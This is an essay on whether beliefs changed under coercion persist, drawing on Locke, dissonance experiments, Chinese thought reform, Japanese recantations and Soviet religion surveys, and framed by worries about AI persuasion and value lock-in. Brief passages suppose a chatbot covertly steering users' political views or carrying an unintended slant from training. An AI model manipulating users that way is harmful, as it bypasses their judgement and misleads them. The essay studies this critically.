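# Whether coerced changes of belief last, and what that implies for AI persuasion

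## What counts as a coerced change of values, and what counts as lasting

Russians and East Germans both lived under state atheism, a government policy of suppressing religion and promoting unbelief. After Communist rule ended, many Russians again called themselves religious, but most East Germans did not.

States, churches and armies have often tried to make people change their beliefs and values. Some of the changes vanished when the pressure ended, some outlived the regime by generations, and some campaigns left people more attached to their old beliefs. The subject has recently drawn interest from people who work on artificial intelligence, some of whom fear value lock-in, where the values held by the powerful become very unlikely to change again. An AI system that talks to a large part of the population looks like one way this could happen. Russia seems to be evidence against that fear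 and East Germany evidence for it, but we can't rely much on either case until we know what changed in each country, what means the government used, and how long a change has to hold before it counts as lasting.

### Coercion, persuasion and manipulation

Coercion means getting someone to act or speak a certain way by threatening a penalty or withholding something they need. Persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons, evidence or appeals that they can weigh and reject. Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing their judgement, usually unnoticed, rather than by threats or open argument.

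Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The definition doesn't mention convictions. A threat can make someone sign a statement of belief, but it doesn't directly change what they believe. "Coerced change of values" is therefore shorthand for a change in what people believe or care about that resulted from a campaign in which coercion played a necessary part, such as forcing people to say things or closing churches.

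Manipulation is harder to define. According to Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and perverts the way the person decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the rival definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The definition above belongs to the first group and shares its known weakness: nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice, yet most people would call them manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks that no clear boundary exists, and he may be right.

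A school that teaches only one view is usually a mixture of coercion, persuasion and manipulation, so it is more useful to ask which part had which effect than to give the whole a single label. A law that fines parents for keeping a child at home is coercive, but it compels only attendance. The lessons may consist of reasons and evidence, which looks like persuasion. But pupils can weigh and reject what they are taught only if they have something to compare it with, and a teacher can manipulate them with true statements alone by choosing which ones to present. If a university place depends on giving the approved answer, that is also coercion, but of what pupils say.

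Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern debate on coercion, raised a related question and left it open. If earlier coercion has removed an option so completely that a person never thinks of it, has anyone coerced that person into not taking it? Suppose a child grows up in a town where the state closed the last church before she was born. She may never have faced a threat, so it seems better to say that the state shaped her, although it coerced her grandparents.

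A job open only to party members can be seen as either an offer or a threat. Philosophers commonly tell the two apart by using a baseline, the situation a person would be in without the proposal. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts Nozick's example of a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Similarly, a candidate who refuses to join the party is no worse off than non-members usually are, but loses a post that ought to go to whoever can do the work.

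David Zimmerman argued, in an amendment to this view, that an offer coerces when the person making it also prevents the other from doing better elsewhere. An example is an employer who offers a castaway a pittance while making sure that nobody builds a boat. One can reply that the coercion lies in stopping the boats and the offer merely exploits it, but the distinction hardly matters here. A party can hire only members for its own newspaper without coercing anybody, but if it controls every school, hospital and factory, it is withholding something people need.

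The remaining case is a chatbot with an undisclosed aim. Suppose a company uses one to steer users towards a political position with true statements and decent arguments. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and the case is doubtful on that definition because users can see the arguments. Radim Belohrad's account fits better, since he says manipulators conceal their intentions by projecting motives that differ from their real ones. Alan Strudler counts a method as manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it, which suggests a practical test. One could tell half the users about the sponsor. If their views shift as much as the other users' views, the arguments changed their minds and this was persuasion, even if it was shabby. It was manipulation if the effect disappears among the users who were told.

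Another problem is that a chatbot may not intend anything. Its slant might be an accident of training that nobody at the company wanted. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation could still cover that case if someone was careless, because he describes the manipulator as disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to the person being influenced.

### Practice, profession, belief and value

Practice is what people do, such as attending services, fasting or baptising a child. Professed belief is what they say they believe when asked. Private belief is what they think is true, whether or not they say so. A value is something a person cares about. It differs from a belief because two people may both think that God exists while only one would give up a promotion for their faith.

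People's behaviour, their public statements, their private beliefs and how much they care about those beliefs can each change without the others. A teacher under state atheism may stop going to church to keep her post, tell every official that she has no religion, and go on believing. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social or political pressure. John Stuart Mill saw the same thing in Victorian England, where he wrote that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". Conversely, after the regime falls, the teacher's brother may have his children baptised because the neighbours do, even though he is not a believer. Someone may also keep a belief for life while slowly ceasing to care about it, which is easy to miss because they would give the same answer to a survey question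 about God every year.

An attendance count, a census and an anonymous questionnaire measure different things, so religion could have come back by one measure but not by another.

### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman developed an influential account of how people can change outwardly without changing inwardly. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, started from the everyday observation that some people conform to their group's norms without accepting them. He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that went against their own views, then had them write essays on the subject. Some pupils were strongly encouraged to support the message and assured of an attractive reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, later reported that the pupils under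 the most pressure conformed most in their essays, but the freer group showed the most attitude change on before-and-after questionnaires. That held even for those who had written against the message.

Two categories soon seemed too few to Kelman. Ideological conversion and so-called brainwashing went beyond outward conformity and changed underlying beliefs, but the new beliefs were not fully part of the person's own value system and still depended heavily on outside support. He therefore added a third process between the other two. Kelman (1958) published the model's first experimental test in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*.

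In compliance, a person accepts influence in order to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, the motive is a relationship that forms part of how the person defines himself, as with a recruit who thinks what the regiment thinks. In internalization, the person accepts the new belief or behaviour because it fits values he already holds. Each process has its own source of power and its own way of ending:

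| Process | Source of the influencer's power | When the change shows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Control over things the person needs | When the influencer can observe the person | Rewards and penalties no longer seem to depend on conforming |
| Identification | Attractiveness | When the relationship is on the person's mind | The relationship no longer seems the way to a satisfying identity |
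| Internalization | Credibility | Whenever the underlying values bear on the issue | The person comes to see a better way of serving those values |

To test this, Kelman varied the source of the speaker's power and measured the conditions under which students' opinions changed. Black college freshmen each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The recordings presented the speaker as able to supply or withhold resources, as attractive, as credible, or, for comparison, as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one when the speaker was fresh in their minds and could see their answers, one when the speaker was fresh in their minds but could not see their answers, and one when neither condition held. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed the change only when the speaker could see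 their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker also showed it when their answers were hidden, but only while the speaker was fresh in their minds. Those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

In a later experiment, Kelman presented a message about a proposed programme of science education and linked it either to groups the listeners admired or to the value of personal responsibility. Linking it to the value produced attitudes that were more flexible, more complex and less dependent on the speaker. This hints at how an observer might recognize internalization, since people who have made a view their own tend to express it in their own way and apply it to new questions.

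These experiments are a limited test of such a broad claim, because the students heard only one recording and a speaker who seems to control resources is very different from a secret police force. The results support the model's account of what each kind of change depends on, but they don't show how many years a change will last. Still, the model gives a clear prediction for what happens when a regime falls. Compliance should end as soon as people believe that nobody is watching. Identification should end when people no longer want to belong to the party or be associated with its leader, which could happen well before the fall or long after it. Internalized belief should survive both the end of surveillance and the loss of that attachment.

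That last prediction raises a problem. If people internalize a belief because it serves values they already have, it is unclear how a government could give them entirely new values. This seems hard to do with adults and easier with small children, whose values are still forming. "Internalization" is also commonly used in a looser sense that is more useful for discussing children. In this sense, people internalize a belief or value when they adopt it as their own, so that they hold it in private and without supervision, however they acquired it.

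### What it means for a change to last

The EA Forum's *Cultural persistence*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses "persistence" for customs, beliefs and behaviours that continue over time. Imposed changes need a narrower definition, so here persistence means how much of a change remains at a stated time after the pressure or message that caused it has stopped.

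Whether a change counts as lasting depends on the stated time and on who holds the belief. A change that is intact after a month may be gone after ten years. The people who first gave way to pressure may keep a belief until they die without passing it on, or they may hold it half-heartedly while their children hold it firmly. The second outcome depends on transmission, in which parents, schools, peers and media pass beliefs and values to the next generation.

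The hardest thing to establish is whether a change still depends on pressure. A maintained change lasts only because the pressure behind it continues. A self-sustaining change goes on after the pressure stops, usually because families and institutions now pass it on. The two look the same while the regime stands, because the churches are empty either way. The surest way to tell them apart is to remove the pressure, which is why the collapse of a government is so informative. Some cases are unclear even then. Mill thought that the stigma attached to a legal penalty often had more effect than the penalty itself, and stigma can outlive the law. If neighbours go on despising believers without official prompting, the change is best counted as self-sustaining, because society now reproduces it. If a new government keeps the old penalties under another name, the change is still maintained.

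People often confuse rebound with backlash. Rebound is the return of the beliefs or practices that were suppressed. Backlash is a move beyond the starting point, in the direction opposite to the one intended, caused by the pressure itself. Suppose citizens rate the importance of religion at 70 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a campaign against religion lowers this to 30. The fall is 40 percentage points (pp), the unit in which persuasion studies report shifts on such a scale. If the average is back up to 60 ten years after the campaign ends, the rebound is 30 points and 10 of the original 40 remain, so persistence at ten years is 25 percent. An average of 85 would mean a full rebound to 70 and perhaps 15 points of backlash. Backlash can also happen during the campaign, for example if the average rises from 70 to 80 while people are still being arrested.

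People may have lied when they reported 30. If their private belief stayed at 65 throughout, a later climb from 30 to 65 is a rebound only in what they professed. The starting level of 70 is also not always the right point of comparison, because opinion drifts even without coercion. If a similar region that had no campaign fell from 70 to 50 over the same years, the campaign accounts for only 20 of the 40 points lost by people still at 30. Likewise, an average of 85 is not evidence of backlash if the region without a campaign also rose to 85.

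### AI persuasion

AI persuasion occurs when a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language) changes what a user thinks, whether in conversation or as a tutor, companion or search tool, even if nobody planned the change. A search tool can change minds by what it leaves out, and a companion may do so through something close to Kelman's identification, because the user values the relationship. The term covers manipulation as well as persuasion in the strict sense. AI persuasion seldom involves coercion, since a chatbot usually can't penalize users, although a government could make its use compulsory or a school could grade pupils on agreeing with it. Researchers measure the effect in percentage points, immediately after a conversation and sometimes again weeks later. If a user talks to the same system every day, the conversations may be all that maintains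 the changed view, and this would become clear only after they stopped.

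## Can force change what a person believes?

In late 1685 the English philosopher John Locke wrote a letter against religious persecution. Churchmen had defended persecution for centuries by citing "compel them to come in", a line from the Gospel of Luke that St Augustine applied to the church (Goldie, *Locke on Religious Toleration*). Locke thought persecution unchristian, but he also argued that it can't work, which would be a reason against it even for a ruler with no scruples. If he was right, the question of how long coerced beliefs last doesn't arise, because force can only produce compliance.

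### Locke's argument and the gap in it

The argument in Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) has four steps:

1. A government has only outward force to work with, such as fines, prison and pain.
2. Force acts on the will. It gives people a reason to choose one action over another.
3. Nobody can believe something by choosing to believe it.
4. So force can't produce belief.

Locke wrote that the understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force". He added that God accepts only sincere belief, so a person forced to worship gains nothing by it.

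We don't seem able to choose our beliefs. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the Thames flows through Paris, you can say that it does, and you may badly want to believe it, but you can't do so just by deciding to. A threat therefore can't make a man believe something by getting him to decide to believe it. But it might make him decide to do something else, which might change his mind, so it doesn't follow that force can't change beliefs. Jolley (2017), in *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In?*, mentions Blaise Pascal, who agreed that nobody can believe at will but thought that a person could go to Mass, mix with believers and pick up their faith.

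Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, replied to Locke in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690). He granted that force convinces nobody by itself. But most people, he thought, take their religion from habit or prejudice and never examine it, and moderate penalties can make them consider arguments they would otherwise avoid, so that the arguments, rather than the penalties, convince them. Locke claimed not to understand how this would work, and in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691) Proast stood by his claim that force can do some service "indirectly and at a distance".

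Under this scheme the state coerces attendance and leaves the change of belief to persuasion. Suppose a law fines a man for missing church. He goes to save the money, hears fifty sermons a year, and after some years comes to agree with them. Augustine had reported something similar from North Africa. He wrote that he at first opposed using force against the Donatists, a rival church, but changed his mind partly because his own town had joined the Catholics for fear of the imperial laws and now seemed to detest its old church. He was hardly a neutral witness, and he couldn't know how many of his neighbours were conforming only out of prudence.

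Locke replied to Proast that if the aim is to make people think, it makes little sense to fine only dissenters, since plenty of people in the established church have never thought about their religion either. A magistrate can see whether a man attends church but not whether he considers what he hears there, so in practice the penalty stops as soon as he conforms. Locke also argued that every ruler thinks his own religion is the true one, so a principle that lets rulers use force to promote the true religion will, in most of the world, let them promote a false one.

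The point about pews is sound and applies to any regime that tries to measure conviction by attendance. The point about rulers is a reason not to use force, and it is most worrying if force works. John William Tate, a political theorist, thinks that in these later letters Locke abandoned his claim that persecution is irrational, though he didn't think he had run out of arguments.

Three centuries later, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron revived the objection in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). He argued that although people can't choose their beliefs, they can choose what to read and whom to listen to, and force can influence those choices. A government that knows which books would shake people's faith can protect that faith by banning the books. Waldron didn't think Locke could dismiss the protected belief as not genuine, since most sincere believers also owe their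 beliefs to what they happened to hear and not hear. He called Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". His criticism leaves intact only the narrower claim that punishing unbelief, without doing anything else, is an irrational way to convert people, because punishment alone gives them no grounds for believing.

Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, disputes this reading and denies that Locke argued from the persecutors' point of view. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* bases Locke's case on how badly people react to persecution, not on any division between the will and the understanding. On that view, Locke was making a prediction about human behaviour. Proast made one too, and both predictions can be tested.

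### Forbidden toys

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested how a threat affects the wishes of the person who obeys it. They worked with 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then put the child's second favourite on a table, said not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. Every child went through both versions in random order, about 45 days apart.

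No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, so both worked equally well on behaviour. Afterwards the children ranked the toys again:

| Condition | Toy fell in the ranking | No change | Toy rose in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| No threat, toy taken away (11 children) | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The bottom row comes from a later session, in which the experimenter carried the toy out with him. The children wanted it more afterwards, perhaps because he had drawn attention to it or because they were bored with the other four. The severe threat produced almost the same pattern as no threat. The children obeyed it, but it had no visible effect on how much they wanted the toy, as Locke would have expected. Under the mild threat, however, more than a third of the children came to want the toy less.

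It is less clear how long this lasted. When the children ranked the toys again 45 days later, five of the eleven who had heard the mild threat first put the forbidden toy lower than before, and one put it higher. Of the eleven who had heard the severe threat first, two put it lower and three put it higher. The difference is in the expected direction, but as Aronson and Carlsmith acknowledged, it is not statistically significant with so few children.

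*Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (Freedman, 1965) reported a follow-up experiment on behaviour. An adult told primary-school boys not to play with a very desirable toy, a battery-powered robot, and threatened them either mildly or severely. Nearly all of them obeyed. Several weeks later they had another chance to play with it, this time without a threat. According to Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, 77 percent of the severely threatened boys played with the robot, compared with 33 percent of the mildly threatened boys, so the milder threat had the more lasting effect.

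This is the best experimental evidence that pressure can have an effect that lasts after it stops, but it is limited to toys, a few dozen children and a gap of weeks. The effect may also depend on age. The textbook chapter *Psychological Reactance* describes a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen in which preschoolers came to like a forbidden toy less, while fourth graders came to like it more.

### Cognitive dissonance and the 2024 replication

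The usual explanation for why a weaker threat changes a child's attitude more is cognitive dissonance, a theory that Leon Festinger published in 1957. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. A child who leaves a toy alone knows that he likes it and also that he isn't playing with it. If a furious adult has threatened to take everything away, the threat explains his restraint. If the adult would only have been annoyed, the threat is a poor reason to hold back, and the child can make sense of his restraint by deciding that the toy isn't much good. Self-perception, a rival theory that OpenTextBC's *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* favours, doesn't involve discomfort. It holds that the child notices himself ignoring the toy and infers that he doesn't care for it.

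Rewards seem to work the same way. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the best-known example. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a boring task was interesting. The people who got $1 were more likely to say afterwards that they had found it interesting. Kelman's schoolchildren also fit the pattern, since they changed their minds least when he pressed them hardest.

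If the theory is right, a government could win real converts by using just enough pressure to get the behaviour while letting people think they chose it. Terror would be self-defeating, because it gives everyone a complete excuse for complying. Later researchers treated this sense of choice as central. In the standard experiment, known as induced compliance, students write an essay against their own opinion. Researchers tell some students that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. The students who feel free should change their minds more.

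Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the students heard that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. Some were reminded that they could decline and then wrote arguments for the rise, while others were simply told to write them. A comparison group, also free to decline, wrote about other policies. Students rated their support for the rise from 1 to 9 right after writing, and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

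Support rose by 1.00 point among students who argued for the fee rise freely, by 0.97 among those told to argue for it, and by 0.47 in the comparison group. Writing the arguments therefore raised support by about half a point, or between 6 and 7 percentage points, and the freedom to refuse had no detectable effect. Even the students who had argued for the rise remained strongly against it, at around 2.6 out of 9. The 1983 study on which Vaidis and colleagues based their design had found a very large effect of choice, but it had only ten students in each group.

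Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, pointed out that students who simply got the instruction may never have felt forced. They still rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale, at 4.4 out of 9, against 6.5 for those who got the reminder. Another group of defenders reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer had changed their minds more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that low-choice groups in several older studies had reported feeling even freer, and those studies had still counted as successes. They also noted that a student with firm opinions might both feel less free and be harder to persuade, which would produce the same correlation. They agree with the defenders that one failed experiment doesn't refute the theory.

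I think the case for the recipe for real converts is now much weaker, though some evidence remains. That evidence comes mainly from small experiments, some of them with young children. The replication didn't test the effect of a severe threat, since nobody threatened the students who got the plain instruction. But it removes the strongest reason for thinking that adults must feel free before their own behaviour changes their minds.

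The result that held up is that people who compose arguments for a view move a little towards it, whether or not they had much choice. Discomfort doesn't seem to be the cause. The students who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted than the comparison group, as the theory predicts, but those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the fee rise. A simpler explanation, close to what Proast had in mind, is that the students thought of some reasons and found a few of them decent. The effect is also small, and the experimenters measured it within minutes.

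### Thought reform in Chinese camps and prisons

In the early 1950s, China's new Communist government tried to remake the thinking of Chinese intellectuals, foreigners it had arrested and soldiers captured in the Korean War. The Chinese called this "thought reform", but the journalist Edward Hunter called it "brainwashing", and many Americans feared that the Communists had found a way to replace a person's beliefs.

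Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed American prisoners of war on their release in 1953, found that their captors had used fairly ordinary methods. The camp staff separated officers from their men and moved anyone who emerged as a leader. They tended to hold back letters from home unless the news was bad. They lectured the prisoners for hours, then had them discuss the lectures in small groups until everybody gave an acceptable answer. They demanded written self-criticism and rewarded cooperation with food and privileges. They also recruited informers, so the men stopped trusting each other.

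The Chinese indoctrination programme for American prisoners in the Korean War was fairly effective at changing behaviour. Julius Segal, who studied the returning prisoners for the Army, classed about 15 percent of them as collaborators and 5 percent as resisters. The rest had mostly tried to stay out of trouble. But of the roughly 4,400 Americans who survived the camps, only 21 refused to go home, and most of those later left China. The psychologist Edgar Schein concluded that the programme had got many prisoners to collaborate but had converted very few.

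These results are also a problem for Proast's argument. Force had made the prisoners attend to arguments, in many cases for more than a year, and hardly any came to agree. An obvious reason is that they had grown up in the country the lecturers denounced and could check the lectures against memory. Segal noticed that many of the men who disliked communism still gave the Chinese credit for what they had done in China, and that some thought communism would suit Asia though it wouldn't work in America. The lectures seem to have had more effect when they covered subjects the prisoners knew little about.

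In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners, most of them recently released from Chinese prisons, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had left the country. A typical Western prisoner spent his first weeks in chains, with little sleep. Interrogators questioned him at night, and his cellmates accused him during the day. Once he began to confess, his conditions improved, and he spent most of his waking hours in group study with his cellmates. Some prisoners came to half-believe the stories of espionage they had invented to satisfy their interrogators.

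Many of Lifton's Western subjects crossed into Hong Kong unsure what they believed. Yet he counted only a handful as apparent converts, and when he followed up many of his subjects a few years later, most had rejected what their captors had taught them, though some still felt guilt or fear. His 1961 book, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, lists the features that such programmes share. The first is milieu control, meaning control over everything a person hears, reads and says, which ended for his Western subjects when they were released.

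Most people who went through thought reform stayed in China, and neither study includes them. Lifton's Chinese subjects had chosen to leave, so he was bound to hear from people on whom the reform had failed or worn off. Even some of them remembered real enthusiasm while living in their study groups.

### The recantations of Japanese communists

Communists in Japanese prisons changed sides in far greater numbers. A 1925 law had made it a crime to join any organisation that aimed to abolish private property or alter the *kokutai*, the national order centred on the emperor. In June 1933 Sano Manabu and Nabeyama Sadachika, two Communist Party leaders serving life sentences, announced that they had broken with the party. They rejected Moscow's authority and the demand to abolish the monarchy, and called for a Japanese socialism under the emperor.

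By the Justice Ministry's count, 415 of 1,370 prisoners awaiting trial and 133 of 393 convicted prisoners followed them within about a month. Within three years, roughly three-quarters of the convicted prisoners had recanted. The Japanese word for this is *tenkō*, a change of direction. Ward's *Ideological conversion as historical catachresis* describes how officials specialising in "thought crime" managed the wave of defections.

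The prosecutors relied more on isolation, delay and a show of kindness than on violence, though some of their methods were brutal. The novelist Kobayashi Takiji died in police custody in February 1933 after a beating. A prisoner might wait years for trial, and recanting was usually the way to get released. Officials arranged visits from Buddhist chaplains and passed on appeals from parents, and family was among the most common reasons prisoners gave for recanting. After release, officials and private societies, some of them staffed by former communists, helped the converts find work and monitored them. *Tenkō* (Steinhoff, 1991), the main sociological study in English, treats the recantations as both a means of repression and a way of bringing dissenters back into society.

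The ministry counted statements, and a prisoner who wanted to go home had a strong reason to make one. The sincerity of these statements was tested in October 1945, when the American occupation authorities ordered the release of political prisoners and the old controls collapsed.

Some of those who recanted later returned to communism, but others did not. The writer Nakano Shigeharu, who had recanted in 1934, rejoined the Communist Party in 1945 and soon represented it in parliament. Sano and Nabeyama remained anti-communists for the rest of their lives, and another former left-wing writer, Hayashi Fusao, became a prominent defender of Japan's war. The revived party took its leaders largely from the few who had never recanted, such as Tokuda Kyūichi, who had spent 18 years in prison. All of these men were well known, and it is much harder to say what the hundreds of ordinary members believed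 after 1945.

Still, some of the Japanese changes outlasted the regime by decades, while almost none of the American ones lasted after the prisoners returned home. One likely reason is that recanting took a Japanese communist back towards what his parents and teachers believed, whereas an American prisoner would have had to give up nearly everything he had learned as a child. Their lives after release also differed. The American returned to a country where almost nobody shared his captors' views. The Japanese convert returned to his family, and often to a job that depended on his good conduct, in a country that was growing more nationalist. In some cases, this pressure lasted twelve years. Both explanations predict the same outcome, so these cases can't separate them.

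### What is left of Locke's claim

Locke was right that a threat is not evidence, and punishment alone has a poor record of changing minds. But he went too far in concluding that force cannot change belief, because force can also be used to control what people hear and whom they live among. Proast saw part of this, but he thought forcing people to pay attention would be enough. The soldiers in the Korean camps paid attention for months and went home unpersuaded.

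The stronger method is to control people's surroundings, so that they have little to compare the official view with and the people they depend on share it. A prison can do this only while it holds someone, but a state that runs the schools and newspapers can do so for decades, and it can start with children, who have no earlier beliefs to go back to.

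## Outward conversion and hidden belief

Japan's Justice Ministry could count how many people recanted but not how many had changed their minds, and anyone who tries to measure belief under a coercive regime has the same difficulty. If enough people were lying, a belief that seems to return after the regime falls may be one they had held all along.

### Kuran's theory of preference falsification

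Fear of the police is only one reason for preference falsification. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran's examples include an intellectual who hides approval of an unpopular theory to avoid ridicule, and a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be a Christian.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turned the idea into a model. A government stands at position 0 and an opposition at position 1. Each person has a private preference *x* somewhere between the two, but has to side with one of them in public. Two things matter to him. One is his reputation, since each side rewards its supporters, and a bigger side can reward them more. The other is his integrity, which suffers more the further his public position is from *x*. If he expects a share *S* of the population to side with the opposition, he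 joins it when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F and f are the rewards the opposition and the government can offer, N is the value he puts on being honest, and all three rise with the number in the brackets. The formula omits his effect on who governs, which is too small to matter. A man who detests the government (*x* = 0.9, say) will still cheer for it if he thinks almost everyone else will. Kuran had already used a similar model to explain why India's caste system lasted so long. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from watching each other, describes the outcome as high declared support for a regime that most people privately oppose.

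Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others who must come out against the government before he will. In *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments, Kuran showed how much can depend on one threshold. Ten people might have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent of their group. The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10 percent of the group is protesting. Everyone else is waiting for at least 20 percent, so the protest stops there.

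Now suppose the second person has a bad experience at a government office and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins the first protester, which makes 20 percent, enough for the third person to join. The three of them bring in the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. Only the last person, who would join only if everybody did, stays home.

Visible opposition has risen from 10 to 90 percent although only one person in ten has changed her mind, and only slightly. A much larger change can have no visible effect. If the most loyal member of the original group had dropped from 100 to 20, there would still have been only one protester. In the same way, if believers are waiting for their neighbours to go to church first, the churches can fill within a year or two of a ban ending without anyone being converted.

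Kuran's main evidence is that well-informed people badly misjudged countries on the edge of revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1990 Kuran had a question added to a survey of East Germans, and about three-quarters said their own revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

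We would expect surprise if people were hiding their views, but surprise doesn't show how many were. When the Shah founded a single political party, most prominent Iranians rushed to join. Kuran's evidence that many of them resented it comes from accounts that came out after the revolution, when it was prudent to say one had resented the Shah. Some may really have changed their minds after joining. Kuran himself credits Khomeini with winning over Iranians of almost every class.

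### Soviet believers in 1937 and the 1960s

The Soviet League of Militant Atheists aimed to make the whole country secular by 1937. The census that January included a question about religion. Paul Froese's *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* reports that just over 56 percent of those counted declared themselves believers. The government suppressed the census and left religion out of all later ones.

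Census-takers came to these people's homes and wrote down their answers at a time when the police were arresting priests in large numbers. Some believers hoped that a high count would persuade the authorities to reopen churches, but it's hard to imagine many atheists claiming a faith they didn't have. The true share of believers was probably higher than 56 percent.

About thirty years later, Soviet researchers surveyed 60,000 people in the Voronezh region of southern Russia. They sorted them into convinced believers, wavering believers, the non-religious, convinced atheists and active atheists. The two groups of believers together made up only 22 percent. Froese gives three reasons for doubting this:

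1. An independent estimate for 1970, which drew on data from religious groups, put believers at around half of the Soviet population.
2. The survey classed 12 percent of people as active atheists, meaning that they tried to convert others. In the whole country that would come to about 29 million people, yet the official society for atheist propaganda had only 1.8 million members.
3. A religious revival followed the fall of the Soviet Union, which suggests that many people had been hiding their faith.

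The first reason depends on a figure that Froese reports inconsistently. He writes that 52 percent were believers, but his table lists 48 percent as religious and 52 percent as non-religious, so one is probably an error. The difference hardly affects his argument. It matters more that religious groups have as much reason to overcount believers as Soviet officials had to undercount them, and that the estimate covers the whole Soviet Union, including Catholic Lithuania and Muslim Central Asia, rather than one Russian region.

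The second reason supports the view that people, or the researchers classifying them, exaggerated their zeal more than it supports the view that believers denied their faith. The third concerns people's behaviour more than twenty years later, when many of those surveyed had died and younger people had grown up, so we can't infer from it what a farm worker in Voronezh believed in 1967.

The breakdown by education gives some reason to suspect that people hid their faith, but it doesn't settle the matter either. The survey classed 69 percent of illiterate people as religious, 26 percent of those with primary schooling, 1 percent of those with secondary schooling and none of those with higher education. Graduates had the most to lose by admitting to a faith, so some of them were probably lying. But they had also received the most atheist teaching, and they were younger on average than people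 who had never learned to read.

How much belief later rebounded depends on which earlier figure we accept. Suppose that half of the region's people called themselves believers in the 1990s. Belief had then risen by 28 points if the official figure of 22 percent was right, but by only 2 points if the true figure was 48 percent.

Attendance is an even worse guide to private belief. The Russian Orthodox Church had about 54,000 churches in 1914 and 4,200 in 1941, which left many believers with no church to attend. Froese (2008) argues in *Dreams of Secularization* that the collapse of religious institutions and practice did not produce widespread disbelief.

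That may be true of the people who lived through the closures, but it's less clear for their children. In surveys that asked Russians about their childhoods, only about 4 percent of parents were attending church by 1970, and in half of those families the children didn't go with them. Froese thinks the parents wanted to spare them trouble. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argued that when people are this cautious, a new generation hears only what its elders feel safe saying. A child who has never heard anything else can sincerely believe the official view, even if the parents are only pretending to.

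### List experiments

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who, when asked about opposition to Hitler among ordinary Germans, replied, "How would anybody know?" Researchers can now partly answer that question with list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a dangerous opinion without requiring anyone to admit to it directly.

The researchers split a sample at random into two groups. One group reads, say, four harmless statements and reports how many of them they agree with, without saying which. The other group reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the war." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about half of the second group must have agreed with the extra statement, but nobody can tell which people did.

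Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub ran a list experiment on about 3,000 Russians in April 2022, weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 68 percent said they supported the war. The list experiment put support at 53 percent. If both figures are right, 15 percent of the sample claimed support they didn't feel, but a majority did support the war.

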